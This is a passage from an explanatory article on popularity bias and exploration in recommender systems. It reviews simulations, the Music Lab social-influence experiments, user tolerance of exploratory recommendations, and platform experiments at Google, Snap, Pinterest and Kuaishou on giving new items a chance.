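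On data from the review site Epinions, the average popularity of recommended items would rise by about one rating per round if the recommendations were random, simply because users keep adding ratings. The actual rise was much larger, so the growing totals alone can't explain it.

Holzleitner and colleagues then reordered the recommendations to favour less popular items. When given enough weight, the reordering reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation on the larger MovieLens dataset. It often had little effect on Epinions, where users had rated a much smaller share of the items.

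Each user in this simulation picks an item at random from 30 recommendations and gives it a rating that does not depend on the item, so an excellent film and a terrible one are equally likely to succeed once recommended. The simulation can therefore show whether a recommender concentrates attention, but not whether good items stay undiscovered or whether anyone ends up worse off. The table compares the choice rules in the main studies.

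| Simulation | How users choose | Can they choose something the system did not recommend? | Do items differ in how much users enjoy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar | By closeness to their tastes, with a boost for the recommended product | Yes | Yes |
| Chaney and colleagues | By appeal and position in the list | Partly, because the program mixes in new items | Yes |
| Mansoury and colleagues | From the list, favouring the top | No | Only through estimated ratings, which do not affect the choice |
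| Barlacchi and colleagues | From the list, or by popularity and past habits | Yes, unless the adoption rate is 1 | No |
| Anwar and colleagues | By estimated enjoyment, using the recommendation as a clue | Yes | Yes |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | At random from the list | No | No |

A simulated recommender that favours popular items is almost certain to concentrate consumption if users can choose only what it recommends. When users have their own tastes, the outcome depends on how strongly recommendations influence them, which the researchers set themselves. Barlacchi's team acknowledged that the choice rule in their 2025 study of Amazon leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty, all of which affect what people buy in shops.

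A simulation that starts from real records looks more realistic than it is, because the program generates every choice after the first round. The Amazon records cover the two years that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated, so researchers could compare the simulated purchases with the real ones. The 2025 study leaves such checks to future work, and *Multiversal Simulacra* notes that researchers still have much to learn about validating simulations. Even a close match would not show what people would buy without a recommender, because Amazon was already making recommendations when customers made those purchases.

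The adoption rate is just as hard to estimate. Zeng and colleagues cite a Netflix estimate that 75% of its users' choices came from some form of recommendation, but 0.75 can't simply be used as the rate, because some of those users would have watched the same film anyway. The feedback loop depends on how often a recommendation changes someone's choice, and simulations have to assume a value for this.

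## Experiments with recruited participants

Researchers can recruit people, control what each of them sees and record what they pick, which lets them measure how strongly a recommendation changes someone's choice. They can also restart the same small market several times, which is impossible with a real platform's history.

### Why one history is not enough

Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. They may have misjudged it, or its success may have owed a lot to luck. Sales figures cannot show which, because they record only one course of events. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) imagine going back to the day the book came out and letting events run again several times. If the book became a hit every time, its own qualities would explain its success, but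 if it became a hit in one run and flopped in the others, chance would have played a large part.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran an experiment known as Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people visited a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Most were American teenagers and young adults who came from Bolt, a site popular with that age group. They could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it for free.

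An independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's download counts started at zero.

One such world could have shown whether download counts make success more unequal, but not whether the same songs would become the most popular again. The eight worlds had the same songs, starting point and kind of participants, so if different songs became the most popular in different worlds, the cause had to be chance, amplified by the way people responded to earlier choices.

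Two groups of listeners will differ a little even if nobody sees any counts. The researchers therefore made the independent group twice as large as each world, with about 1,400 people instead of 700. They split it in half at random, measured how much the halves differed, and repeated this 1,000 times to get a baseline.

Each song's share of downloads in the independent group, where nobody could follow others' choices, also provided a measure of its quality. Salganik and Watts prefer to call this "appeal" because what a particular group of people likes is not necessarily good.

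The test would have failed if participants had already known the songs. According to *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability*, the researchers excluded bands that toured widely or had many visitors to their web page. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining bands. Asking participants which bands they knew was less useful, because 14% claimed to have heard of a band that the researchers had made up.

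### A random grid and a sorted list

The first 7,149 participants saw the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The next 7,192 saw them in a single column. In the eight worlds, this column ranked the songs from most to least downloaded, while the independent group saw them in random order.

Sorting the songs strongly affected which ones people tried. In the grid, participants who could see the counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the sorted list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

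Download counts made success more unequal in both versions, and much more so in the sorted list:

| Version | Gini coefficient without counts | Gini coefficients in the eight worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Sorted list | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Every world with a sorted list was more unequal than every world with a grid. Salganik and Watts compare the difference to the gap in income inequality between countries such as France and countries such as Nigeria.

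The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between all pairs of worlds. A song with 6% of downloads in one world, 3% in another and 1% in a third would have differences of 3, 5 and 2 percentage points, an average of 3.3. They then averaged this measure over all 48 songs. In both versions, download shares differed clearly more between worlds than between the halves of the independent group.

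Unpredictability was also about 50% higher in the sorted list than in the grid. But a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that sorting makes success more unequal is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the winners harder to predict.

The two versions also ran one after the other with somewhat different people. Women made up 36% of participants in the grid version and 74% in the list version because the researchers recruited from different parts of Bolt. They doubt that this affected the results much.

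It is harder to say why sorting mattered so much, because a song at the top of the list had both a high download count and the best position on the page. Someone who ignored the counts and started at the top would still have favoured the most downloaded song. People were also slightly more likely to try the least popular songs, at the bottom of the list, perhaps to go against the crowd or perhaps because of where those songs appeared. If position explains much of the result, a platform that hides download counts could still concentrate attention by sorting items by popularity.

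The chart also ranked songs by total downloads rather than downloads per listen. With listening rates of 50% for the top song and 5% for a song in the middle of the list, the middle song would have needed ten times as many downloads per listen to gain downloads as fast.

### How much quality mattered

Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. The share of downloads varied most for the best songs, so success was harder to predict than failure. Rank varied most for songs of middling quality.

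A song's average success across the eight worlds was closely related to its appeal. The songs' average ranks in the grid and list versions had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But a real market has only one history, and in any single world luck could easily hide the differences in appeal between songs.

Salganik and Watts illustrate this with an executive who must forecast each song's share of downloads in a world with a sorted list. The error is the sum of the gaps between the forecast and actual shares, and can range from 0 to 2. If the executive knows nothing and gives all 48 songs equal shares, the average error is 0.77. If the executive instead uses each song's exact share in the independent group, the average error falls only to 0.65, an improvement of about 16%.

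Some of the remaining error is systematic. A popularity chart tends to increase the shares of the leading songs, so a forecast based on choices made without the chart will be too low for many of them. An executive who allowed for this could probably forecast somewhat better, but not well enough to know which songs would lead.

In the spring of 2005, Salganik and Watts repeated the list version with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by e-mailing participants in an unrelated earlier study, and assigned them to two worlds and an independent group. The new participants were older, more often male and more international than the earlier ones. They listened to more songs, an average of 7.7 instead of 3.6, and liked them less. Download counts again made success more unequal and less predictable. Inequality with counts was about the same as in the earlier list version, while the Gini coefficient without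 counts was 0.27.

This time, the two worlds differed less from each other than the eight earlier ones had. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to be overlooked because people tried more songs. This fits the bandit models, in which more initial trials make the better option less likely to disappear. But the replication had only one pair of worlds, so it is weak evidence on this point.

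The older audience also preferred different songs. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the earlier list version, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the replication. A chart based on the younger audience would have hidden the song from older listeners who liked it. A personalised ranker might have avoided this, but only with enough data on how older listeners responded to the song.

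### Turning the chart upside down

The Music Lab worlds described so far all showed true download counts. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false counts in an experiment with 12,207 participants. The starting counts came from downloads by earlier participants. One world kept these counts, while in two others the researchers swapped them between songs to invert the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For example, "It Does What Its Told" by Go Mordecai had 10 real downloads but started with 31 in the inverted worlds. After that, new downloads were counted accurately in each world.

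For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity. Early exposure can therefore keep an ordinary song ahead of a slightly better one, though it seems less able to hold back an outstanding song that people can still find and try.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. This second group raises the count of the better option, which leads others to choose it too, until it takes the lead.

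The two-product model of Fleder and Hosanagar shows when this works. In the model, half of all customers accept the market leader, so the product that 70% would choose on their own tends to stay behind once its rival leads. If only a fifth accept the leader, the better product gets 0.8 × 70% = 56% of new sales even while behind, and catches up. It catches up whenever fewer than 29% accept the leader. This limit is lower when the better product has a smaller advantage, falling to 9% if only 55% of customers prefer it.

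The false charts also reduced the number of downloads. Salganik (2008), in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, gives the totals for all four experiments. Dividing them by the number of participants gives these averages:

| Experiment | Downloads per person with true counts | Without counts | With inverted counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 1.16 | 1.10 | – |
| Sorted list | 1.41 | 1.52 | – |
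| Sorted list, older participants | 1.39 | 1.16 | – |
| Inverted ranking | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.09 and 1.10 |

In the last experiment, people in the inverted worlds downloaded about 24% fewer songs than people who saw true counts, and about 14% fewer than people who saw no counts. Like the group without counts, they downloaded about 17% of the songs they heard, but they listened to fewer songs, between 6.2 and 6.4 on average instead of 7.5. Perhaps they gave up sooner because the songs at the top of the list were disappointing.

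In three of the four experiments in the table, people who saw true download counts downloaded more songs than people who saw none. Other people's choices contain useful information about which songs are worth trying, even though following them makes the final ranking a less accurate measure of quality.

The effect on enjoyment is less clear. People may download a song because it is popular rather than because they like it. In the last experiment, people gave the songs they heard similar ratings, averaging 2.71 stars with true counts, 2.63 without counts, and 2.64 and 2.60 with inverted counts. The averages also depend heavily on a minority of very active participants. In the original grid and list versions, the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none.

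### From Music Lab to recommenders

Music Lab tested the effects of showing popularity and ranking by it. In effect, the list version compared a popularity chart with a random order, which gives every song the same chance of a good position. The site did not personalise anything or estimate what people would like, and it did not test a ranker that explores in only a few positions. Most people came once and heard a few songs, so the experiment also can't show whether anyone's listening narrows over time.

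The experiment provides strong evidence that songs can lead popularity charts because of past exposure. The worlds started out equal but had different winners, and false popularity often became permanent. The experiment only partly supports the claim that good songs stay undiscovered, since the best ones usually did well.

Some differences from real services suggest that Music Lab understates the role of luck. All 48 songs fitted on one page, so a determined visitor could find any of them, whereas users of a large service cannot look through a catalogue of millions. Salganik and colleagues expected more songs to increase both inequality and unpredictability. They also thought that marketing and media attention make social influence much stronger outside the experiment. However, a real recommender may have enough data on a song's style and a listener's habits to find the song an audience even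 if it isn't high in the chart.

### How much exploration people tolerate

To make luck matter less, a platform has to show people some items that may not suit them, and they may not like that. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (2018), Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Cornell University tested how much of this exploration people accept. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes the design.

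More than 600 people looked for a film to watch on an invented streaming service. They could save films to a shortlist, and a panel of five recommendations changed as the shortlist did. Depending on the condition, between zero and five of the recommendations were exploratory, and the rest matched the shortlist. The system picked the exploratory films at random so that the experiment could measure the most harm exploration might do. After choosing a film, participants rated the recommendations.

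When the panel included one or two random films as exploration, the researchers found no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people thought the recommendations were. With many random films, all three ratings fell significantly, and the change was fairly sharp. Kim (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, cites the study as showing serious harm to perceived quality when more than 60% of the items are exploratory, or at least four of the five.

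A likely reason is that participants needed only one good film. Three relevant suggestions out of five still gave them a choice, and they could ignore the other two. People might tolerate less exploration in a feed that plays one video after another, because they have to watch or skip each unsuitable video before the next one begins.

Schnabel and colleagues also examined the feedback that a recommender would learn from, such as which films people clicked on or hovered over. One or two exploratory films had little effect on how much people interacted with the recommendations, but interaction fell sharply when there were more. Too much exploration can therefore reduce the feedback it is meant to collect. Suppose two exploratory films get 10 responses each per 100 visitors, but with five, people lose interest and each film gets only 3. The system then collects 15 responses instead of 20.

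Missing clicks also become harder to interpret. Someone who looks at a film and moves on reveals something about their taste, but someone who has stopped looking at the panel because it is full of poor suggestions reveals almost nothing about the film by not clicking. A system that treats both cases as rejection could wrongly rate a good film as bad.

Because the exploratory films were chosen at random, the test was harder than exploration on most platforms, which would normally pick films with a reasonable chance of appealing to the user. People might accept more than two exploratory films out of five if the system chose them well.

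Platforms usually mix exploratory items into ordinary recommendations without telling users. Kim tested whether people would respond better if they knew. Ninety-four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose a film using each of two interfaces. One had two lists, both with unlabelled exploratory films mixed in. The other had a list of ordinary recommendations and a separate list labelled as exploratory.

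People gave significantly more feedback on the exploratory films when they could see which films these were. They also rated the open interface higher for novelty, diversity, transparency, trust and satisfaction. This contrasts with the theory of incentivised exploration, in which the platform persuades people to explore by withholding information. But the theory concerns people who lose something by trying the doubtful option, while Kim's participants had almost nothing to lose by clicking on an unfamiliar film.

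The open interface may also have worked better simply because it kept one list free of unsuitable films, so people who wanted a safe choice knew where to look. Testing the same two lists without labels would have helped to separate the benefit of openness from that of a tidier layout.

Neither study lasted long enough for participants' feedback to improve their recommendations, so both measured the downside of exploration without its main benefit. The Microsoft study could also have missed a small drop in satisfaction caused by one or two exploratory films. If its 600 participants were spread evenly over six conditions, each condition had about 100, and a difference between two groups of that size has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A smaller drop can still matter to a service with hundreds of millions of users, which is one reason platforms also measure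 the downside of exploration on live traffic.

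## Platform experiments that give unknown items a chance

Companies usually test a change to a recommender with an A/B test. They randomly assign users to a treatment group, which gets the new version, or a control group, which keeps the old one, and compare how the two groups behave. This measures the downside of exploration fairly well, because the users who see unproven items, and may enjoy their visit less, are in the treatment group. But it is a poor measure of the benefit, because both groups choose from the same catalogue, so good items found through exploration can reach the control group too.

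### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

Suppose a platform tests exploration by showing unknown videos to half of its users, the treatment group, and finds an excellent one. The recommender now has data on that video, so it shows the video to the other half too. Both groups gain from the discovery, but only the treatment group was shown the bad videos that came before it, so exploration shows up as a loss in the test.

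Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that such a test can favor the worse algorithm. In their model, two bandit algorithms serve different users but learn from the same pool of data. When a greedy algorithm runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When it runs beside an algorithm that explores, its regret stays below a constant because it also learns from the other algorithm's data. The exploring algorithm still incurs regret from its own experiments, so it performs worse in the test.

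In the earlier example of films A and B, an ε-greedy algorithm with ε at 10% keeps losing about 5,000 likes per million viewers. A greedy algorithm that shares data with it loses almost nothing once there is enough data to show that B is better, so the company would choose the greedy one. Neither algorithm would then be exploring when the next pair of films arrived, and the greedy algorithm would lose an average of 20,000 likes or more per million viewers.

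The opposite mistake does not occur in the model, because an algorithm that does worse from exploring too much also looks worse in the test. Companies usually move users to a new algorithm gradually, and Li and colleagues suggest using this rollout as a check. If overall performance falls as more users get the apparent winner, it is probably the worse algorithm.

Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which this leak occurred on a real platform. The treatment group's recommender favoured recently published content, and people in the control group also began to consume more of it, although their algorithm had not changed. The experimenters had assigned whole countries to each group to limit the influence of friends on one another, so shared training data are the most likely explanation.

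### Splitting users and items together

Su and colleagues divided the shared catalogue between the groups. Each group gets a random share of the users and an equal share of the videos, and its users see only its own videos. All videos by one creator go to the same group, so a discovery in one group cannot help the other.

The share of users in the experiment has to match the share of the catalogue they explore. Suppose a full launch would give each new video 100 exploratory showings. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each new video would get only five, too few to change its prospects. If the same users explored only 5% of the catalogue, each new video in that portion would get 100.

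Su and colleagues also needed a measure that exploration could not inflate just by giving videos views, so they used the discoverable corpus. A video stops qualifying for exploration once it has collected a set number of positive interactions, and the measure counts only what the video achieves in the ordinary ranking after that.

The control group used the platform's normal recommender, which did not deliberately explore. For the treatment group, the researchers reserved some positions for videos that were new or had few lifetime interactions. One component picked candidates similar to what each user had watched, and the usual ranking model ordered them. The normal recommender filled the other positions.

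| Positive interactions after exploration ended | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gain from the reserved positions stayed near 50% at thresholds from 10,000 interactions to 10 million. It would have shrunk at the higher thresholds if those positions had mostly found mediocre videos, so this is strong evidence that a recommender without exploration leaves potential hits undiscovered.

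It is less clear that the new hits were better than the videos they displaced. In Music Lab, false download counts turned some ordinary songs into lasting successes. A video that leaves exploration with a record of positive interactions also has a head start over one that never qualified. That alone probably does not carry many videos to 10 million interactions, but it could explain some of the gain at lower thresholds.

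The measure also does not show which videos lost views. If 50% more videos pass every threshold from 10,000 upwards, those videos together receive roughly 50% more interactions. Su and colleagues report no comparable rise in overall use, so most of this attention probably came from other videos. Consumption became more even if the attention came from older hits, but it may not have if it came from moderately popular videos. A Gini coefficient for each group's whole catalogue would help to settle this, but the researchers do not give one, or a figure for how much engagement the reserved positions lost.

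### What the split does to the market

Dividing a catalogue has its own side effects. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured them at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by giving every group the same recommender and varying only the share of creators each group could see. One group of 10% of viewers could see 10% of creators, while a comparison group of another 10% of viewers could see 70%.

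People with the smaller catalogue spent 12.3% less time on exploratory videos and finished 19.0% fewer of them. In a third group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time on these videos fell by 29.8%. Established videos, whose number the split did not reduce, gained slightly. Over the whole feed, the effects were about a tenth as large, but exploratory videos are what such experiments are meant to study.

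Two equally small groups are harmed about equally by their size, so comparing them is still informative, but the comparison describes a poorer market than a full launch would create. The true gain from Google's reserved positions could therefore be larger or smaller than 50%. Shen and colleagues estimate that to keep the loss of viewing time under 5%, each group would have to include 47% of all viewers and creators, so only one experiment could run at a time.

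Gudmundsson and colleagues at Pinterest considered this design and rejected it. They object that dividing every kind of content across three products would cost too much, that results from a small slice of the catalogue are a poor guide to users' experience of the whole, and that thin catalogues annoy users, which limits how many tests a company can run. They instead use ordinary A/B tests and count the positive responses to pins that have not yet had a fair trial. Some discoveries still reach the control group, but Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that this effect is small and would make exploration look less effective than it is.

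### From a larger catalogue to satisfied users

Having more successful videos benefits creators, but it benefits users only if a wider choice improves what they watch. Su and colleagues tested whether it does by hiding a random part of the catalogue from each person in the treatment group for four weeks. Each person's hidden videos stayed the same throughout but differed from other people's, so no video disappeared from the platform. To hide 20% of the catalogue, for instance, a retrieval system that normally fetched 100 candidates would fetch 125, so that the ranking model still had about 100 to choose from after the hidden videos were removed.

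The researchers counted "satisfied daily active users", people who had an interaction that day that they were predicted to be happy with, according to a model based on satisfaction surveys. This number fell at every level of removal. The loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the discoverable corpus, and it grew over the four weeks. Su and colleagues concluded that exploration enlarges the discoverable corpus, which makes users more satisfied in the long run.

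The second step is weaker than the first. Hiding a random tenth of the catalogue takes away a tenth of a person's likely favourites, including established hits. Undiscovered videos are mostly newer and less proven than a random sample, and perhaps worse, so adding them may help much less than removing random videos hurts. The researchers considered removing only the videos that exploration had found, but decided against it because the result would depend on the exploration system they used. They also acknowledge that the benefit of a larger catalogue could level off. They work for the platform they tested and published only relative changes, so outsiders cannot check their calculations.

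Snap's researchers ran a similar test and got a result in the same direction. Hiding a random 10% of the catalogue from each viewer reduced viewing time by 1.18%, with a 95% margin of error of 0.71 points. Hiding 5% had no clear effect. The losses are small because a recommender only needs a few good videos at a time, and a slightly smaller catalogue usually contains a nearly equal substitute for whatever is missing. Shen and colleagues describe this with the formula

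loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of the catalogue that remains and α is lower when exceptional matches stand further above merely good ones. Their test with divided groups gave an α of 14.9 for viewing time. With 90% of the catalogue left, the predicted loss is 1 − 0.9^(1/14.9) = 0.7%, which is within the margin of error of the measured loss. If the formula also worked for additions, a catalogue half as large again would raise viewing time by about 2.8%, and only if the extra videos were as good as the existing ones. Even a large gain in discovery may therefore make a modest difference to the average viewer.

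Pinterest's long-running comparison comes closer to testing the value of new items. One group of users sees only pins created before the experiment began. The other group also sees new pins, but Pinterest hides an equal amount of randomly chosen content from it to keep the two catalogues the same size. In 2025, access to new pins raised the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5%, more than five times the gain for other sessions in North America. Merchants constantly upload new products, so a shopping service with only old ones would soon be out of date.

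The comparison measures the combined value of new content and the system that finds it, and a greedy recommender would also do better with new products than without them. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that the overall gain in successful sessions was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America and 49% larger elsewhere. If the gain had been 2% in 2024, for example, a 24% increase would make it about 2.5%. They credit the growth to their improvements, but the new pins may also have been better in 2025.

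### The neural linear bandit

Reserved positions explore bluntly, because they treat every new video as equally uncertain. Su and colleagues also tested a ranking model that estimates how uncertain it is about each pairing of a user with a video. Their method, the neural linear bandit, applies Thompson sampling to the last layer of an ordinary neural network:

1. The network turns the features of a user and a video into a list of 128 numbers, written φ. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, φᵀβ, for how likely the user is to finish the video. Here β is the list of weights.
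2. During training, the program keeps a running record of the combinations it has seen, in a table of numbers called a matrix: H = εI + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + … The first term is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, and each example then adds one more term.
3. At the end of each training run, the program inverts H once. Doing so after every example would be too slow.
4. When someone opens the app, the program calculates two numbers for each candidate video:

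 mean = φᵀβ

 variance = σ² × φᵀH⁻¹φ

5. It draws a random score from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, converts the score to a probability, and ranks the videos by the results.

The variance is large when the combination of features is rare in past data. The constant σ² controls the overall amount of exploration. Su and colleagues set it to 10 because the resulting uncertainty roughly matched the disagreement between five separately trained models.

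In a reduced version with two features, suppose φ is (1, 0) for a familiar kind of video and (0, 1) for an unfamiliar one, and the program has trained on 400 examples of the first kind and four of the second. The variances are then 10/400 = 0.025 and 10/4 = 2.5. Suppose also that the mean scores are 0 and −1, meaning a 50% and a 27% chance that the user finishes the video. The familiar video's random score usually corresponds to a chance between 46% and 54%, and the unfamiliar one's to a chance between about 7% and 64%. The unfamiliar video ranks higher about one time in four. If its mean is still −1 after 400 examples, it almost never ranks higher.

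Data on one video also reduce the uncertainty about similar ones, which makes the method practical for a catalogue of billions. But a new video that resembles ones already in the data gets little exploration, even if it is much better than predicted. The uncertainty was only moderately higher for new and unpopular videos. Its correlation was −0.35 with a video's age and −0.26 with its popularity, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

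The researchers first ran a six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each group. Positive interactions rose by 2.55% for videos less than three days old and by 1.2% to 1.5% for the other age limits they tried. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. In a separate experiment that split both users and videos, the number of videos passing 100 interactions within seven days of exploration rose by 5.33%, and the number passing 1,000 rose by 5.66%. These gains are far smaller than those from reserved positions, but the six-week test showed no loss of satisfaction.

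People in the treatment group also responded positively to 1.25% more topics, the equivalent of going from 80 topics to 81. This is direct evidence that exploration can broaden what individuals watch, but the effect is small, and some of it may come from people watching more. Su and colleagues suggest that satisfaction rose partly because users found new interests and partly because people who watch short videos like fresh ones. If the second reason is the main one, a greedy ranker that favoured recent uploads might do as well.

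An earlier Google project focused on users' interests rather than unknown items. In *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) concluded from offline analysis and live experiments that exploration can help users fairly soon, and that serendipity, or pleasant surprise, was the quality most worth pursuing for the long term.

### Which items to explore, and who should see them

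Google receives far more uploads than it can test thoroughly. In *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out that giving each upload the same number of showings wastes many of those showings. Some videos would succeed without help, others will fail regardless, and a few promising ones need slightly more than an equal share.

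The system predicts the probability that a video will become discoverable after a given number of exploratory showings. Suppose each video can get at most 1,000 showings. A dance clip that has a 90% chance after 200 showings gets 200. A lecture that has a 60% chance even after 1,000 gets the full 1,000. A blurry clip with a 3% chance gets a smaller number that depends on how its first viewers respond, so the system can still correct a mistaken prediction.

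Given one video that became discoverable and one that did not, the model rates the first as more promising 96% of the time. But a video counts as discoverable if the ordinary recommender later shows it often enough. If that recommender unfairly shows some kinds of video too rarely, the model will learn to rate them as less promising and give them fewer showings. Wang and colleagues say that traffic moved from popular videos to obscure ones after the launch, but they give no figures for the gains or losses.

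The same Google team later worked on finding the right first audience. Their item-centric filter, which Wang and colleagues described in 2025, withholds an exploratory video from a user if

predicted satisfaction < μ − 2s

Here μ is the estimated share of the video's viewers who are satisfied, and s is the standard deviation of that estimate. Both come from a beta distribution, which starts from a prior guess and shifts as people respond:

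μ = (a + satisfied views) / (a + b + all views)

s² = μ(1 − μ) / (a + b + all views + 1)

With a at 2 and b at 8, a video that satisfied four of its first ten viewers has a μ of 30% and an s of 10%, so the filter withholds it only from users with a predicted satisfaction below 10%. Once the video has satisfied 30 of 90 viewers, μ is 32%, s is 4.6% and the limit rises to about 23%. The filter now withholds the video from a user with a predicted satisfaction of 20%, who could have seen it early on, so that showing can go to someone the video suits better.

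In a live test that split users and items, the recommendable corpus grew by 10% although the system used 20% fewer exploratory showings. Two measures of satisfaction rose by 50% and 40%. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes the showings that the model predicts will go worst. The filter can also give a user a worse recommendation. For example, if a video satisfies 60% of its viewers and one person has a 40% chance of liking it, the filter may replace it with a video that this person has only a 30% chance of liking.

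*Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kuaishou reversed the usual recommendation process on its short-video app Kwai. When someone uploads a video, the system searches for 200 suitable users, rather than searching for videos that suit a given user. It gives more weight to expected likes and comments than to viewing time, because creators can see likes and comments but not viewing time. The matched videos get a bonus in each user's ordinary ranking and make up 2% of all showings.

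Reserving users is harder than reserving videos because users may not open the app. Only 49% of the matched users opened it the next day until the engineers began to predict who would visit, which raised the figure to 82%. Without a limit, the system also assigned more than 10,000 videos to some people and none to many others, so it now assigns each person at most ten.

The engineers compared the first version with a recommender that already gave new videos a boost. The number of new videos reaching 1,000 showings rose by 11.7%, and the number reaching 10,000 rose by 8.4%. Four later versions brought further gains, for a compounded total of about 25% at both levels. The system itself supplies only 200 viewers per video, so the ordinary recommender must have shown these videos to more people afterwards. The researchers say that active users and viewing time did not fall, but they give no figures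 for either.

Kuaishou has also built exploration into a newer kind of recommender that generates its list of candidates directly. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a seven-day test at Kwai Brazil in which a version with a reserved quota for new items raised a cold-start measure by 2.09% and usage time by 0.37%. That version also had new components for viewing time and sharing, which may explain the increase in usage time.

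New users may tolerate less exploration than experienced ones. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) found in film and music records that more varied recommendations stopped helping sooner for people with short histories. The evidence is weak because the study scored recommendations partly by whether they included the item the person chose next, and people can't choose unfamiliar items that nobody showed them. Still, the idea is plausible, and Google's neural linear bandit makes no such allowance for new users, since its uncertainty was almost unrelated to how active a user was (a correlation of 0.02).

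### Where to put exploration, and what its data are worth

In the Microsoft study, participants tolerated one or two random films out of five. A television service has less room for error, because people browse with a remote control and rarely search. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) describes how a streaming service with more than 100 million monthly users looked for a place where exploration would do little harm. The service chose a row far down the home page that appeared in about 10% of sessions but accounted for only about 1% of engagement. It named the row "Something Completely Different" and filled it with titles picked at random from those that had passed a basic quality check.

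A second group of users instead got the random titles scattered through their main row of recommendations. That row might produce 20% of all engagement, so adding random titles equal to about 5% of its length would put the same 1% of engagement at risk. Compared with no exploration, engagement rose by 0.28% with the separate row and fell by 0.13% with the scattered titles. Neither change was statistically significant, so the test does not show that the separate row was better, but it does suggest that neither method did much damage.

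The service then used the data from the random row to suggest candidates for the home page. For each pair of titles, it measured how much people who had watched the first title engaged with the second when the random row offered it, and it used the strongest pairs to choose candidates. This raised engagement by 0.94%, a clearly significant increase. But the control group had no additional source of candidates, so some of the gain may come from having one more source rather than from the randomness of the data.

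Su and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the value of exploratory data. They collected data from two groups of users, one with exploration and one without, and trained a separate copy of the same model on each set. They then used both copies greedily, without exploration, to make recommendations to other users. Users were more satisfied with recommendations from the copy trained on exploratory data, and the difference grew over three months. Since neither copy explored for these users, the benefit came from better predictions.

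A university-led experiment shows that such data can have lasting effects, and that a rise in engagement may be undesirable. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted to encourage users to sleep. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted videos of celebrities reminding viewers to sleep, but only for a random group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and their use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

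Luo and colleagues explain this as accidental exploration. The recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and it recommended more after their responses to the campaign revealed this. The campaign was meant to get people to put their phones down, yet it was a success by the usual measure of engagement. Google's survey-based measure of satisfaction is less exposed to this problem than viewing time, but it still depends on a model's prediction of how people would answer.

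### Exploration or better predictions?

Pinterest's PinEqualizer, which Gudmundsson and colleagues described in 2026, combines exploration with attempts to make predictions fairer to new pins. It keeps a separate index of promising new pins, so that some always reach the ranking stage. During training, its engineers randomly hide records of past engagement, so the model has to rely more on a pin's appearance and subject. They also check predictions separately for different kinds of content, because a model can be accurate on average and still underrate new pins.

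For exploration in the narrower sense, Pinterest uses the uncertainty bonus described at the start, in a version of the neural linear bandit that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean instead of drawing a random score. On the search page, the bonus shrinks for pins that are less relevant to the query, so that someone looking for a cake recipe does not get a new but unrelated pin.

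On the page of related pins, the engineers added up the gains from successive launches. Positive responses to under-explored pins rose as follows:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Better features for the ranking model | 18.5% |
| Separate index of new pins | 16.9% |
| Simple uncertainty bonus | 3.1% |
| Neural linear bandit, compared with the simple bonus | 5.3% |

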